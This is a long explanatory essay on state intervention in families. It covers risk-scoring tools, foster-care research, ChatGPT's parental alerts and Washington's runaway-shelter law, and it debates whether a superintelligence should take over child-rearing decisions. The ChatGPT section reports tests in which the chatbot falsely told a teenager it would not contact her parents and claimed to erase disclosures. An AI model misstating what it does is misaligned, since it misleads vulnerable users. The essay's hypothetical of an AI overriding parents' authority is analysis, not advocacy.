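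Both sides can be right, because they make different comparisons. The critics compare staff who use the tool with the tool alone, and the supporters compare staff who use it with staff who had no score. On this evidence, the tool works acceptably only if staff are willing to ignore it. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, is consistent with this. Giving staff the scores reduced children's hospital visits for injuries, even though staff often departed from what the scores implied.

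In 2022 Oregon dropped a tool modelled on Allegheny's. The Associated Press reported in early 2023 that the U.S. Justice Department was looking into complaints that the Allegheny tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Allegheny County revised the tool and was still using it in 2025.

### What removal does to children

Children who have been in foster care do worse than other children on almost every measure, but this does not show that foster care hurt them. Agencies remove children from the most troubled homes, and those children might have done just as badly, or worse, if they had stayed.

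Economists get around this problem by comparing families assigned to stricter investigators, who recommend removal more often, with families assigned to more lenient ones. Many agencies assign investigators in rotation, so which one a family gets is close to chance. The two groups of families should otherwise be alike, so if their children turn out differently, removal is the likely cause.

In an invented example, strict investigators remove 15 children in every 100 and lenient ones remove 10. Later, police arrest 24 in every 100 children from the strict group and 23 from the lenient group. The five extra removals have produced one extra arrest, so removal raised those children's chance of arrest by 1/5, or 20 percentage points. In general, the estimated effect is

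(*Y*<sub>strict</sub> − *Y*<sub>lenient</sub>) / (*R*<sub>strict</sub> − *R*<sub>lenient</sub>),

where *Y* is the average outcome and *R* the share of children removed.

The result applies only to children whom a strict investigator would remove and a lenient one would leave at home, so it excludes cases like a baby with a fractured skull, whom any investigator would remove. The method also assumes that strict investigators affect children only by removing more of them, and not, for example, by arranging more help for those who stay.

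Joseph Doyle used this method in 2007 to study children in Illinois, most of them of school age and investigated in the 1990s. He found that those at the margin generally did better at home. He estimated that 44% of the children who went into foster care had a juvenile arrest, against 14% of similar children who stayed home. Among girls, 56% of those who went into foster care became teenage mothers, against 33% of those who stayed home. The margins of error were wide, but the advantage of staying home was clear enough to influence policy for years. In a 2008 study, he found that marginal children were two to three times as likely to enter the criminal justice system as adults if they had been in foster care.

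Max Gross and Jason Baron reached nearly the opposite result for Michigan in 2022. They studied schoolchildren who were the subject of maltreatment investigations between about 2008 and 2016. Among children whose removal was a close call, foster care roughly halved the chance of being reported again as a victim of maltreatment. It also raised school attendance by 6% and maths scores by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a large gain. In a companion study, they found that foster care reduced crime in adulthood.

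In a 2022 study, Anthony Bald and three co-authors examined children in Rhode Island whose families the state had investigated before the children turned six. Girls whom the state removed from home went on to score higher on tests and were less likely to repeat a grade. The estimated gains were large but imprecise, and the researchers detected no effect on boys. They found no sign that girls had gone to better foster homes or schools than boys, and suggested that young girls may respond more to better care.

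The children's ages can explain part of the difference between the Illinois and Rhode Island results, since a four-year-old probably adapts to a new home more easily than a thirteen-year-old boy. Age cannot explain why the Michigan results differ from Doyle's in Illinois, because the children in those two studies were about the same age. The three studies also measured different things, but Doyle's results on adult crime conflict directly with those from Michigan.

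A better explanation is that foster care itself differed. Illinois had one of the highest rates of foster care in the country in the 1990s, and children there often stayed for years. An agency that removes many children reaches further into ordinary families, so the children in its borderline cases are probably in less danger at home. Michigan removed only a small share of the children it investigated, and most of them went back to their parents within a year or two. The gains there appeared mainly after the children had gone home. Gross and Baron think the parents had improved in the meantime because they had to deal with their own problems, for instance by getting addiction treatment, before they could have their children back.

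If that is right, the Michigan results show that a short separation, during which the parents get help and have a strong reason to accept it, can leave some children better off. They do not show that the state raises children better than their parents do. The study did not test whether the same help would have worked without taking the child away. Under *Nicholson*, judges must weigh the harm of removal against the danger at home, and both depend on how long the child will be gone and what happens to her parents meanwhile.

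### Why scrutiny grew faster than removal

Investigating a family has become easy, but removing a child is still hard. In America anyone can report a family by calling a hotline, and in England a council needs only a suspicion and a few days of a social worker's time to investigate. To remove a child, the council must prove its case to a judge and find someone to care for the child. A place in an English children's home cost about £318,000 a year on average in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office. Social workers also know that removal may hurt the child.

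The wording of the law explains less about how far child protection reaches than one might expect. Enquiries by English councils have risen while the legal threshold for them, "reasonable cause to suspect", has stayed the same. The test for a care order has also kept its wording, and care has grown much more slowly, but applying that test involves a judge, a burden of proof and high costs, so it is hard to tell how much the wording alone restrains councils. A superintelligence that could watch every home for free and offer every child a good alternative would have almost no reason to hold back except the wording.

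## Who tells the parents: ChatGPT's alerts and Washington's runaway law

A superintelligence that watched every home would learn things about children that their parents did not know, and it would have to decide which to pass on. For example, a fourteen-year-old might tell her computer tutor that she cuts herself and beg it to keep the secret. Telling her father would involve the person with the most power over her, against her wishes. Keeping quiet would leave him making decisions about her without the fact he most needs. Either choice could change her life as much as a court order would, even though nobody has moved her or forced a drug on her.

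OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the state of Washington have both had to write rules on when to tell parents. OpenAI's rules increasingly favour telling them, while Washington has widened the exceptions to a duty to do so.

### The lawsuit and the first alerts

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reports their allegation that the chatbot had helped him explore suicide methods. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. When he wrote about leaving a sign in his room so that his family would stop him, the chatbot allegedly advised him not to. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than a hundred times to get help. Even by OpenAI's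 account, ChatGPT had received far more evidence than his parents had that he was in danger.

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes alerting parents only when there are signs that a teenager might be thinking of harming themselves. OpenAI admitted that it would sometimes send an alert when there was no real danger, but thought this better than staying silent.

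### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent and the teenager have linked their accounts. Either can invite the other, who must accept. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the rules as of late November 2026. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. The parent can block ChatGPT at certain hours and switch off some features, but cannot read the conversations. Either can end the link at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

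OpenAI also estimates which users are under 18 from clues such as the topics they discuss and when they use ChatGPT, and it applies the teenage settings when it is unsure, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Since August 2026 it has automatically moved these users to ChatGPT for Teens. But OpenAI can identify a teenager without knowing who the parents are, so a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's gets the stricter settings, but nobody gets an alert.

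Software first picks out a worrying conversation. For self-harm and eating disorders, trained reviewers then decide whether to send an alert, much as call staff in Pittsburgh decide what to do with a risk score. Human review matters because serious danger is rare. Suppose that, among 100,000 linked teenagers, 100 are in acute danger, and that the software catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every hundred of the rest. It would produce 999 false alarms, about eleven for each real one. (These figures are invented.)

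The alert names the type of concern and includes no transcript. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". When the alerts launched, OpenAI was still deciding when to call the emergency services about a suicidal teenager whose parents it could not reach. It now advises parents who fear immediate danger to call the emergency services themselves.

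### A growing list of triggers

| Date | What can now prompt an alert |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm |
| July 2026 | OpenAI bans the teenager's account over violence |
| September 2026 | Behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT ends a conversation, or suspends the account for a time, over a serious concern about violence |

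OpenAI added the July trigger after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that the company had banned the suspect's account without telling the authorities, and that its chief executive later apologised. As in the Peter Connelly case in England, a terrible case that people had missed led an institution to lower its threshold for acting.

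Each addition is easy to defend, since eating disorders can kill and parents would want to know if their child was planning an attack. OpenAI also tried to limit the violence alerts by excluding fiction, gaming, political discussion and "general anger", according to an update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its launch announcement.

Even so, the wording of the alert rules has loosened. In 2025 reviewers looked for "acute distress". For eating disorders, they now look for behaviour that "may be associated" with a disorder and "could signal a health concern". In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft cites a 2023 analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. A positive screen is not a diagnosis, but a reviewer who applied the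 wording literally could alert many families. In about four months, the trigger for a violence alert went from a permanent ban to a single ended conversation. OpenAI now warns that violence alerts may go through a different review process, whereas that summer's version of its rules, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, described trained reviewers for both kinds of alert.

### Missed cases

So far the system seems to err mostly by not alerting parents. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested it for its report *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent and posed as children in crisis for between five minutes and an hour at a time. No parent got an alert, even though the testers wrote openly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

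Two longer tests on linked accounts produced four alerts. Before ChatGPT for Teens came out, testers sent 990 messages over several weeks, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged to call for crisis help. The parent received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first such message. After the release, testers sent 450 messages, 251 of them serious, and the parent received two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on that subject. None of the four alerts showed when the conversation had taken place.

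OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. That may explain some of the missing alerts, but some of the new accounts had been linked for longer. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one of them is. This fits the results, but four alerts are too few to establish it. The tests are much stronger evidence that a frightened child's first disclosure can go unnoticed.

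Age estimation did no better. Testers used accounts registered to nineteen-year-olds, sent about 1,000 messages over a week and said they were thirteen. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

The tests are little help in judging how often false alarms occur, since all four alerts concerned accounts full of alarming messages. OpenAI seems not to have published a count of false alarms. When ChatGPT for Teens came out, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, also wanted to know how many families had linked accounts and how often the system failed to send a needed alert. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the system sends too many alerts or too few.

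### When the parent is the danger

One of the invented children was Amara, fourteen, whose mother was dead and whose father abused her. A tester posing as her wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." No alert went out, so the test could not show whether a reviewer would have held one back.

OpenAI's published rules make no exception for a dangerous parent. A reviewer who read Amara's words might well decide not to alert her father, but the rules don't require this. Amara could refuse to link her account, or link it to a safer guardian if she had one. If she has already linked it to her father, ending the link notifies him, which could put her in danger. An adult user can choose a trusted friend to receive alerts about suicide, but a teenager's alerts go only to the linked parent or guardian.

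Teachers and doctors who suspect a parent of abuse can report it to a child-protection agency. Axios noted that ChatGPT was not subject to the reporting rules that apply to human therapists. OpenAI has set up a way to refer threats against other people to the police, but it has announced nothing similar for a child whose parent is hurting her.

A teenager also needs to know who might hear what she writes. In one test, ChatGPT told a sixteen-year-old with a linked account that it would not contact her parents, although the alerts were on. In another, a child described hearing voices, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to tell no one. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it suggested talking to an adult. OpenAI's principles call for extra care with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. A false promise of secrecy is worse than an honest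 policy of either alerting parents or keeping the secret, because a teenager may reveal something she would otherwise have kept from her parents.

### Runaways in Washington

A licensed youth shelter in Washington State that takes in a runaway child must normally contact the parents within 72 hours. If it has a compelling reason not to, it contacts the state's child-welfare department instead. Fear that the parents would abuse the child has long been such a reason. In 2023 the legislature added another, which applies when the child is seeking or receiving gender-affirming treatment or reproductive health services. *Washington state law helps hide certain runaway kids from their parents* (MacKinnon, 2026), an article sympathetic to the parents, identifies the measure as Senate Bill 5599.

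Supporters of the law argued that a transgender teenager whose family has rejected her may sleep on the street if she expects a shelter to call home. The shelter must still report to the department, and state law directs the department to try to tell the parents about the report and to offer help reuniting the family. The shelter does not have to call the parents itself, but it may.

A group of parents sued. According to OPB's *US Supreme Court to hear challenge to Washington runaway youth law* (2026), they argue that the law will allow their children to get medical treatment, including gender-affirming care, without their consent. The 2023 exception concerns notice and does not change whose consent a doctor needs, but a parent who does not know where her daughter is can hardly take part in the decision. The parents also have a good point about how the exception works. Withholding notice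 because of abuse requires grounds to fear the particular parents. Under the newer exception the child's request for care is enough, so even a mother who would have supported her daughter can be left uninformed.

The U.S. Supreme Court is deciding whether the parents can challenge the rules at all, not whether the rules are constitutional, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear parental rights dispute involving Washington notification laws* (6 December 2026). To sue in a federal court, people must show that a law has injured them or is about to. Here, that would require a child to run away, go to a licensed shelter and seek this kind of care, and the shelter to decide not to call the parents. Both lower courts dismissed the suit, as Inquisitr's *Supreme Court weighs if parents backed by 22 states can sue* (2026) reports. Twenty-two Republican-led states and the Trump administration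 support the parents. The state says that no shelter has reported a runaway seeking gender-affirming care. That weakens the parents' claim that they are in danger of injury, but it also makes the exception look less necessary.

The justices heard the case on 7 December, and MacKinnon thought the conservative ones seemed receptive to the parents. Whatever they decide, the standing rule works badly for a law about secrets. The parent with the clearest injury has a child in a shelter that chose not to call her, so she may never find out. A superintelligence that kept children's secrets would put every parent in that position, unable to appeal a decision they had never heard of.

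### What parents say they want

Most parents would presumably want to know if their child was suicidal, but they also have views about the child's ordinary conversations with an AI. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten American parents of children aged four to fifteen about an AI that could join in make-believe games. The parents thought its ability to play any character and respond to a child might help a shy child, or a parent who was bad at pretending. They feared the same ability might weaken the child's imagination, win her affection and take the place of people. They opposed using it without clearly understanding how it worked and how it would affect their children over the years.

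Ten parents discussing an imagined product cannot represent all parents, and their children were mostly younger than ChatGPT's teenage users. Still, they worried that they would be unable to manage their children's use of AI, and an emergency alert would not resolve that worry. They saw the AI as a new social presence in the family and wanted it to behave appropriately, as well as to have technical safeguards and parental controls. OpenAI gives parents some control over settings but almost none over what ChatGPT tells a child about friendship or God. More control may not help much. Torney and Radesky say that parental controls fail most families because people do not understand them or do not turn them on.

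### Two ways of being wrong

Telling a dangerous parent can get a child beaten or thrown out. Keeping a good parent in the dark can cost a child the person most likely to save her. Let *d* be the chance that the parent is dangerous, *B* the harm of telling a dangerous parent, and *G* the harm of not telling a good one. Telling is the better bet when (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dB*, which means when

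*d* < *G* / (*G* + *B*).

If telling a dangerous parent is as bad as not telling a safe one, the authority should tell unless the parent is more likely than not to be dangerous. If it is nine times as bad, the authority should tell only when *d*, the probability that the parent is dangerous, is below 10%.

This partly justifies both defaults. A teenager who has agreed to link her account probably has a parent she can live with, and when she is suicidal *G* is enormous. Runaways are much more likely to be fleeing someone, and a few days' delay usually harms a good parent less while the child is safe in a shelter. But evidence about the particular family should override the default. Amara's message raises *d* far above the average for linked accounts, and Washington's newer exception should not apply when a shelter has good reason to think the parents are kind.

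The formula also makes the choice look starker than it is, because there are people other than the parents to tell. Washington sends the information to a public agency when it does not go to the parents. OpenAI could do something similar, or let teenagers name another adult to be contacted, such as an aunt, in advance.

OpenAI is more likely to hear about a failure to alert parents than about an alert that leads to abuse. Adam Raine's parents could sue and testify, but a girl whose father beats her after an alert is unlikely to do either, and OpenAI might never learn of it. A company that responds to lawsuits and headlines will tend to add triggers for alerts. Legislators who hear mostly from teenagers rejected by their parents may lean against notifying parents, as Washington's did.

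A superintelligence would know much better which parents were dangerous, so *d* would usually be close to zero or one. That would resolve Amara's case but not the dispute in Washington, where many of the parents would never hurt their child but would refuse the treatment she wants. Unless she is a mature minor who can decide for herself, an authority that keeps quiet so that her parents cannot refuse has overruled them, and it should need the same grounds as it would to overrule them openly.

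## If a superintelligence would raise the child better

Suppose Ana and Paul have a second child, Leo. They love him and will look after him about as well as most parents do. A superintelligence forecasts that he would do somewhat better with a couple across town who want a baby, and much better if it raised him itself. An English judge would not consider either plan, because nobody expects Leo to suffer significant harm.

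Almost everyone thinks Ana and Paul should keep him. Lady Hale said public authorities have no right to improve on nature, but she did not explain why a family's claim should outweigh a child's prospects. Some philosophers have tried to explain it, and one thinks parents have no such claim.

### The best available parent

The philosopher Anca Gheaus (2021) begins *The Best Available Parent* with the power parents have to decide where a child lives and much of what she does each day. Liberals accept such power over people who agree to it. When someone cannot agree, they accept it if it serves her interests or protects other people's, but not on the grounds that it benefits whoever holds it.

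Gheaus thinks children's interests deserve the same protection as adults', so she applies the same rule to parents. A baby cannot agree to anything, and longing to raise him gives no one a claim to control his life. The right to raise him therefore belongs to whichever willing person would do it best for him.

In a shorter version, *The Best Available Parent* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she compares parents to the guardian of an adult who cannot manage his own life. An older sibling might greatly value being the guardian, but she thinks this matters only if it would make the sibling a better one.

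Some philosophers reply that people who create a child owe him care, and so must have the right to provide it. Gheaus answers with the example of a man who pushes a non-swimmer into the water. He has a duty to get her out, but if a better swimmer is ready to go in, he may not stop that swimmer on the grounds that the duty is his. At most he owes the rescuer compensation.

The view is milder than it sounds. It covers only who first gets the right to raise a child. Once a child has settled with adequate parents, losing them would usually hurt her more than better parents could help her. A newborn already has a relationship with the woman who carried him, and that will often make her the best parent for him. Wealth doesn't count for much, because Gheaus thinks parents should give a child no more than a fair share of advantages, such as expensive schooling, that put other children at a disadvantage.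 Patience, kindness and good judgement do count, and other children lose nothing when one child gets more of them.

Gheaus also separates authority over a child from a close relationship with him. She thinks only the best available parent should have authority, but anyone whose company would be good for the child may seek a lasting relationship with him. His parents should not be allowed to exclude such people for their own convenience.

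### How much depends on ignorance

In practice Gheaus would leave nearly all babies where they are, and one of her main reasons is the "formidable difficulties" of finding out who would be best for a particular newborn. People have always disagreed about what makes an excellent parent, and they cannot predict what a baby will need. She says it would be "madness" to break the bonds formed in pregnancy in the search for an optimal parent. She makes an exception for disputes in which people can tell who would be better and some disruption is unavoidable, such as a custody case between separated parents.

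A superintelligence that could forecast Leo's life would remove much, though perhaps not all, of this difficulty. Gheaus suggests that there may be no single best parent for a child, because whoever raises him will shape his values. Leo might become a devout man who is glad of his religious childhood or a musician who is glad of his musical one. Ranking those lives requires a view of which is better, which a forecast can't provide. This argument supports parents against someone who would raise their child differently, but gives them little support against someone who would make him healthier, kinder and happier by standards that Ana and Paul share.

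Gheaus accepts that another adult might be so much more capable than the birth mother that this adult should have authority over the child, while the mother keeps a close relationship with him. This concession has little effect while no one can measure such a gap. If a superintelligence could measure it, the concession would apply to some babies in every maternity ward.

If the superintelligence is itself the better carer, it applies to nearly all of them. Gheaus writes about human adults and assumes that a few committed people who stay for years serve a child better than a well-run orphanage. But a machine could stay for years too. Someone might object that a child needs parents who love him and that a machine can't love. If that is right, the superintelligence should have counted that loss in its forecast for Leo, and the example assumes it did.

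The harm of breaking a child's attachments does not rule out the transfer, because on Gheaus's account authority over a child can be transferred without moving the child. Leo would not be separated from anyone. He could still sleep above the restaurant, with Ana feeding him and Paul singing to him, while the superintelligence chose his bedtime, school and doctor and decided whether the family could move away. The same arrangement could be made for Nina, who is seven.

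In *Sufficientarian Parenting Must be Child-Centered* (2017), Gheaus had given another child-centred reason for leaving adequate parents alone. She imagines extraordinarily good parents who want to adopt a child whose own parents are merely adequate. If the state allowed this, she argues, people who feared losing a beloved child would not become parents, and most children would be worse off. This is a good argument as long as children need people to volunteer as parents. If a superintelligence could raise any child better than those people, deterring them would mean fewer births, but it would not make the children who were born worse off.

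She also considers ignoring trivial advantages, such as singing slightly nicer lullabies, and comparing parents only by how well they protect a child from harm. This would be a weak limit, because she counts even better comfort after the death of the family cat as protection from harm, and she notes that children have endless occasions for small suffering as they grow up. A superintelligence could always spare Leo a little more of it. Gheaus does not discuss such an authority and might well object to it, but her premises seem to contain nothing that would leave Ana and Paul in charge.

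### What parents would lose

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, the best-known defenders of the opposite view, argue in *Family Values* (2014) that adults' own interests help justify the right to raise a child. They point to four features that no other relationship combines. A child depends on her parents and cannot leave. The parents are responsible for how her life goes. They shape what she believes and cares about, even without meaning to. And she loves them without weighing whether they deserve it.

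Meeting the responsibility of raising a child teaches many adults things about themselves that they could not learn any other way, and Brighouse and Swift think many people cannot flourish fully without it. They conclude that an adequate parent may raise a child even when a better parent is available.

Gheaus replies that this would seem wrong in any other setting. After an earthquake, a slow rescuer may badly want to help, and rescuing someone may be the best thing he ever does, but the victims shouldn't have to wait for him. She also asks readers to imagine that storks bring babies, so no one has been pregnant with them. She thinks hardly anyone would then give a baby to an adequate applicant if a better one were available.

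Her other reply is that adults can get most of what Brighouse and Swift describe from a close relationship with a child, without having authority over him. Ana could still love Leo and be loved by him, but her place in his life would be more like a grandmother's. She would no longer be responsible for how his life went, and Brighouse and Swift think much of the value lies in that responsibility.

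The philosopher Matthew Clayton defends parents' interests by arguing that people lose a little as children by having less than the best parents, but gain more as adults by being allowed to raise children. Gheaus objects that some children die young and others grow up unfit to be parents, so they never receive that gain. If a superintelligence were available, the trade-off would also be worse for everyone else, because the childhood loss would be larger and the adult gain about the same.

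Shields (2022), in *Won't Somebody Please Think of the Parents?*, attacks Gheaus's view more directly. He points out that her liberal rule requires only that parents' power serve the child. Guaranteeing every child a good enough upbringing would also satisfy that rule, so she needs a further argument for giving each child the best one. Gheaus can partly answer this objection. Even if Leo is entitled only to a good enough upbringing, someone still has to explain why Ana and Paul should provide it when others would do more for him. If she is right about authority, the explanation can't be that Ana and Paul want to raise him.

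The dispute therefore depends on whether parents' interests count, and Shields has some persuasive cases that they do. He describes a parent who is doing a good job when someone else could do slightly better, perhaps because they have other children who would make good siblings. Taking the child would devastate the parent for a small gain. She would lose someone she loves, whereas the slow rescuer loses an opportunity. If only the child's interests mattered, a woman who left a dreadful job for her dream job in a slightly worse area could also lose her child, as Shields points out. A state could even move children from adequate poor parents to richer ones, within a country or across the world.

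In *The Best Available Parent and Duties of Justice*, Walters (2022) raises a related worry that Gheaus's view is hard to reconcile with the duty not to perpetuate historical injustices. Gheaus agrees that poverty is a problem for her view. She replies that society owes compensation to people it has unjustly deprived, and that this compensation may make them the best parents for their own children.

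Shields also doubts that authority over a child can be separated from time with the child as neatly as Gheaus supposes. If the parent with authority wants to emigrate with the child, a friend who has a right to see him must either be able to stop the move or stop seeing him. Ana's place in Leo's life would be secure only if she had some power over the superintelligence's decisions about him.

Shields seems right that parents' interests matter, at least once they are raising a child. It is less clear whether they matter enough to protect Ana and Paul. In earlier work he proposed that an upbringing is good enough when what the child loses, compared with the best alternative, is no more significant than the parents' interest in raising her. This protects nearly all parents today, when the alternative is a foster home or a slightly more patient couple. But as the alternative improves, the child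 loses more by staying with her parents, while their interest in raising her stays the same, so parents could stop being good enough without doing anything differently.

Hoffmann's Danish article *God nok* ("Good enough") disagrees with Shields and argues for an absolute threshold. The test is whether a child's upbringing falls below a fixed level, regardless of how she compares with other children. That level would not rise if a superintelligence became a better carer. But a child just above it would get no help, even if the superintelligence could easily give it.

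Tomlin (2023), in *What Does the Best Available Parent View Require?*, finds Gheaus's view underspecified and less radical as policy than it first appears. He argues that attempts to specify it turn into familiar ways of balancing competing interests. One reason appears in Gheaus's own example, in which Julie and Jane both need a parent. One adult would be ideal for either girl, and another would be very good for Julie but slightly less good for Jane. Gheaus would give Jane the ideal parent and Julie the other, so Julie does not get the best parent for her. This compromise is necessary only while good parents are scarce, and a superintelligence could raise both girls and every other child.

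### Parental rights for the child's sake

Law professors Clare Huntington and Elizabeth Scott defend parental rights without relying on parents' interests. In *The Enduring Importance of Parental Rights* (2022), they think these rights should remain central to family law because they are good for children. Strong rights keep the state from disrupting a child's relationship with her parents, which matters most for poor families and families of colour, whom officials watch most closely. The rights also leave decisions to people who are well placed to know what a particular child needs. Letting someone else enforce a different decision would expose the child to litigation and the risk of losing her family. Huntington and Scott accept that the state may step in when a parent's conduct puts a child at significant risk.

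They share Gheaus's starting point, that parents' rights have to serve the child, and differ from her mostly about its practical consequences. They may well be right about the present, but their case compares parents with judges and social workers. *The (Not So) New Law of the Child*, a Yale Law Journal article, makes the same comparison and would give decisions to parents "above all other possible candidates", including state officials and judges. A superintelligence that knew Leo better than Ana did, and never needed to go to court, would be a different kind of candidate. Huntington and Scott's earlier article, *Conceptualizing Legal Childhood in the Twenty-First Century* (2020), describes the law's effort to promote child wellbeing as "research-driven". If research showed that children did better when a superintelligence decided, that approach would support letting it decide.

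The argument about stability holds up longer, because a child can need her parents however capable the alternative is. It counts against taking her away, but has little bearing on who should choose her school. The argument about bias might hold up too. *Parental Rights* (Huntington, 2024) endorses these rights as protection for marginalised families against state intervention. A superintelligence need not share caseworkers' prejudices, but it could pick them up if, like the Pittsburgh tool, it learned what a bad home looks like from their files.

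### A perfect parent substitute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers machine parents in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would live for if superintelligence went well. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that exercise and study would lose their point too, since machines could condition people's bodies while they slept and edit new skills into their brains.

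Parenting might lose much of its point in the same way. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's remark that a superintelligent AI "could build a perfect parent substitute". A parent might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". This would be so even if children need imperfect parents, because the imagined nanny is "flawed in all the right ways", as Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes it, and would already supply whatever disappointments are good for a child.

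Bostrom is asking about purpose, not about who should have the power to decide, and slightly harming a child is not obviously a reason for anyone to stop a parent. But his remark shows how broadly "harm" can be defined. If a parent harms a child whenever someone else would have done better, a rule against harm amounts to the best-interests standard.

In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom also says there is value in continuing an existing relationship between two particular people, even if a robot could do the parent's job better. He thinks this might hold even if the robot looked exactly like the parent and nobody noticed the switch, for anyone who cares about truth in relationships. This is a reason, including for Leo's own sake, to keep his real mother in his life, though it supports her staying with him more clearly than her keeping authority over him.

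The effect on adults is harder to judge. The writer Calum Chace, who reviewed the book, says parenting could not take up enough of a very long life to give it a purpose. He may be right, but a person can care deeply about something that takes up twenty years out of five hundred.

### When acting pays

A small model can test the reasons for restraint. It is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that a child is coming to harm. Let *b* be the gain from acting if she is, and *c* the damage from acting if she isn't. Let *k* be a fixed cost of acting in either case, such as the fright of having officials in the house. The expected benefit of acting is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *k*, so acting pays when

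*p* > (*c* + *k*) / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose that stopping a serious harm, such as untreated diabetes, is worth 10, and stopping a slight one, such as Nina's tiredness, is worth 1. A present-day agency is clumsy, and taking a child from a family where nothing is wrong does nearly as much damage as a serious harm, so let *c* be 8 and *k* be 2. A superintelligence could send a tutor where an agency would send the police, and could correct a mistake by the next morning, so let its *c* be 0.5 and its *k* be 0.1. The last row of the table adds 3 to *k* for whatever a society loses when an authority rather than a family decides how to raise a child.

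| Authority | *c* | *k* | Acts on serious harm (*b* = 10) when | Acts on slight harm (*b* = 1) when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day agency | 8 | 2 | *p* is above 0.56 | Never |
| Superintelligence | 0.5 | 0.1 | *p* is above 0.06 | *p* is above 0.4 |
| Superintelligence, counting family self-government | 0.5 | 3.1 | *p* is above 0.34 | Never |

The agency leaves Nina alone even if it is certain that she is tired, because acting would do more harm (2) than good (1). It doesn't need a principle about family rights to reach that result. An agency that cared only about children, and knew how clumsy it was, would behave as if it had a harm threshold. In the second row, the threshold almost disappears. The superintelligence acts on a 6% chance of serious harm, and sends Nina to her aunt's if it is 40% sure that she is tired.

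A superintelligence would usually be much surer than that. When *p* is 1, *c* no longer matters, because an authority does that damage only when it is wrong. Acting is then worthwhile whenever *b* is greater than *k*, so *k* is the harm threshold. A perfectly informed superintelligence would therefore correct every harm worth more than 0.1, including the harm done by many bedtimes. If it also gave weight to family self-government, it would correct only harms worth more than 3.1.

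Even in the third row, the superintelligence would intervene at a 34% chance of serious harm, while the agency waits for 56%. Parents who refuse insulin for their child would get no extra protection from intervention.

The value of 3 for family self-government is not derived from the model. But anyone who would leave Nina with her parents and still save the diabetic child, when the facts of both cases are certain, must accept a *k* between 1 and 10. A flat figure is also crude, because ordering a single transfusion takes much less control from a family than taking over a whole childhood.

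The more serious difficulty is that *b* can grow. If the superintelligence could improve an ordinary child's life by 5, it would override every ordinary parent, even though *k* is still 3.1. Shields's test fails in the same way, because it amounts to checking whether *b* is greater than the parents' interest. A fixed cost keeps the superintelligence out of ordinary families only if *b* counts relief from harm below a fixed level, as Hoffmann's threshold does, and excludes the other benefits of a better upbringing.

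### Which reasons for restraint survive

Mill, Wald and *Before the Best Interests of the Child* give five reasons for holding the state back, and the most familiar is that the state makes mistakes. The model represents this problem with *p* and *c*, and it mostly disappears with a superintelligence. *The Kids Aren't Alright* (Kianpour 2023) wants the state to do more even without a superintelligence, and objects to a system that moves children only after their parents have abused or neglected them. That objection is much stronger when the authority can foresee the harm. The remaining risk is that a superintelligence with a false idea of childhood would apply it to every child at once, whereas parents make different mistakes in different homes.

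Another reason was that intervention itself hurts children. This harm accounts for *c* and part of *k*, and it shrinks to almost nothing when the intervention is a tutor or a pill. Separation would still hurt a child, because her attachment to her parents doesn't depend on how skilled the official is who breaks it. How much it hurts is uncertain even now, since studies of foster care in Illinois and Michigan found opposite results.

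People can disagree about *b* because they disagree about what makes a life good, and knowledge does not remove that disagreement. Munby and a Chareidi father could agree on exactly how each school would affect a child and still disagree about which was better for her. There is much less to disagree about when a child is dying of diabetes, so this reason protects parents mainly where the harm is contested.

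Brighouse and Swift's view implies that *k* should include parents' own interests, while Gheaus's implies that those interests shouldn't count at all. If *k* includes them, the superintelligence will leave some children with harms it could have ended. If Leo asked at twenty why nobody had helped him with a harm worth 2, part of the answer would be that it mattered to his parents to make the decision themselves. That would be hard to tell him, but it may be no harder than telling Ana that her interest in her son counted for nothing.

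The last reason, the danger of concentrated power, supports the fixed cost better than parents' interests do. Gottlieb (2026) argues that the earliest American parental-rights cases rest on a theory of this kind. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on teaching young children in foreign languages, and in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), it struck down a law requiring children to attend public schools. On Gottlieb's reading, parents' right to direct their children's upbringing is essential to keeping a country pluralist and self-governing.

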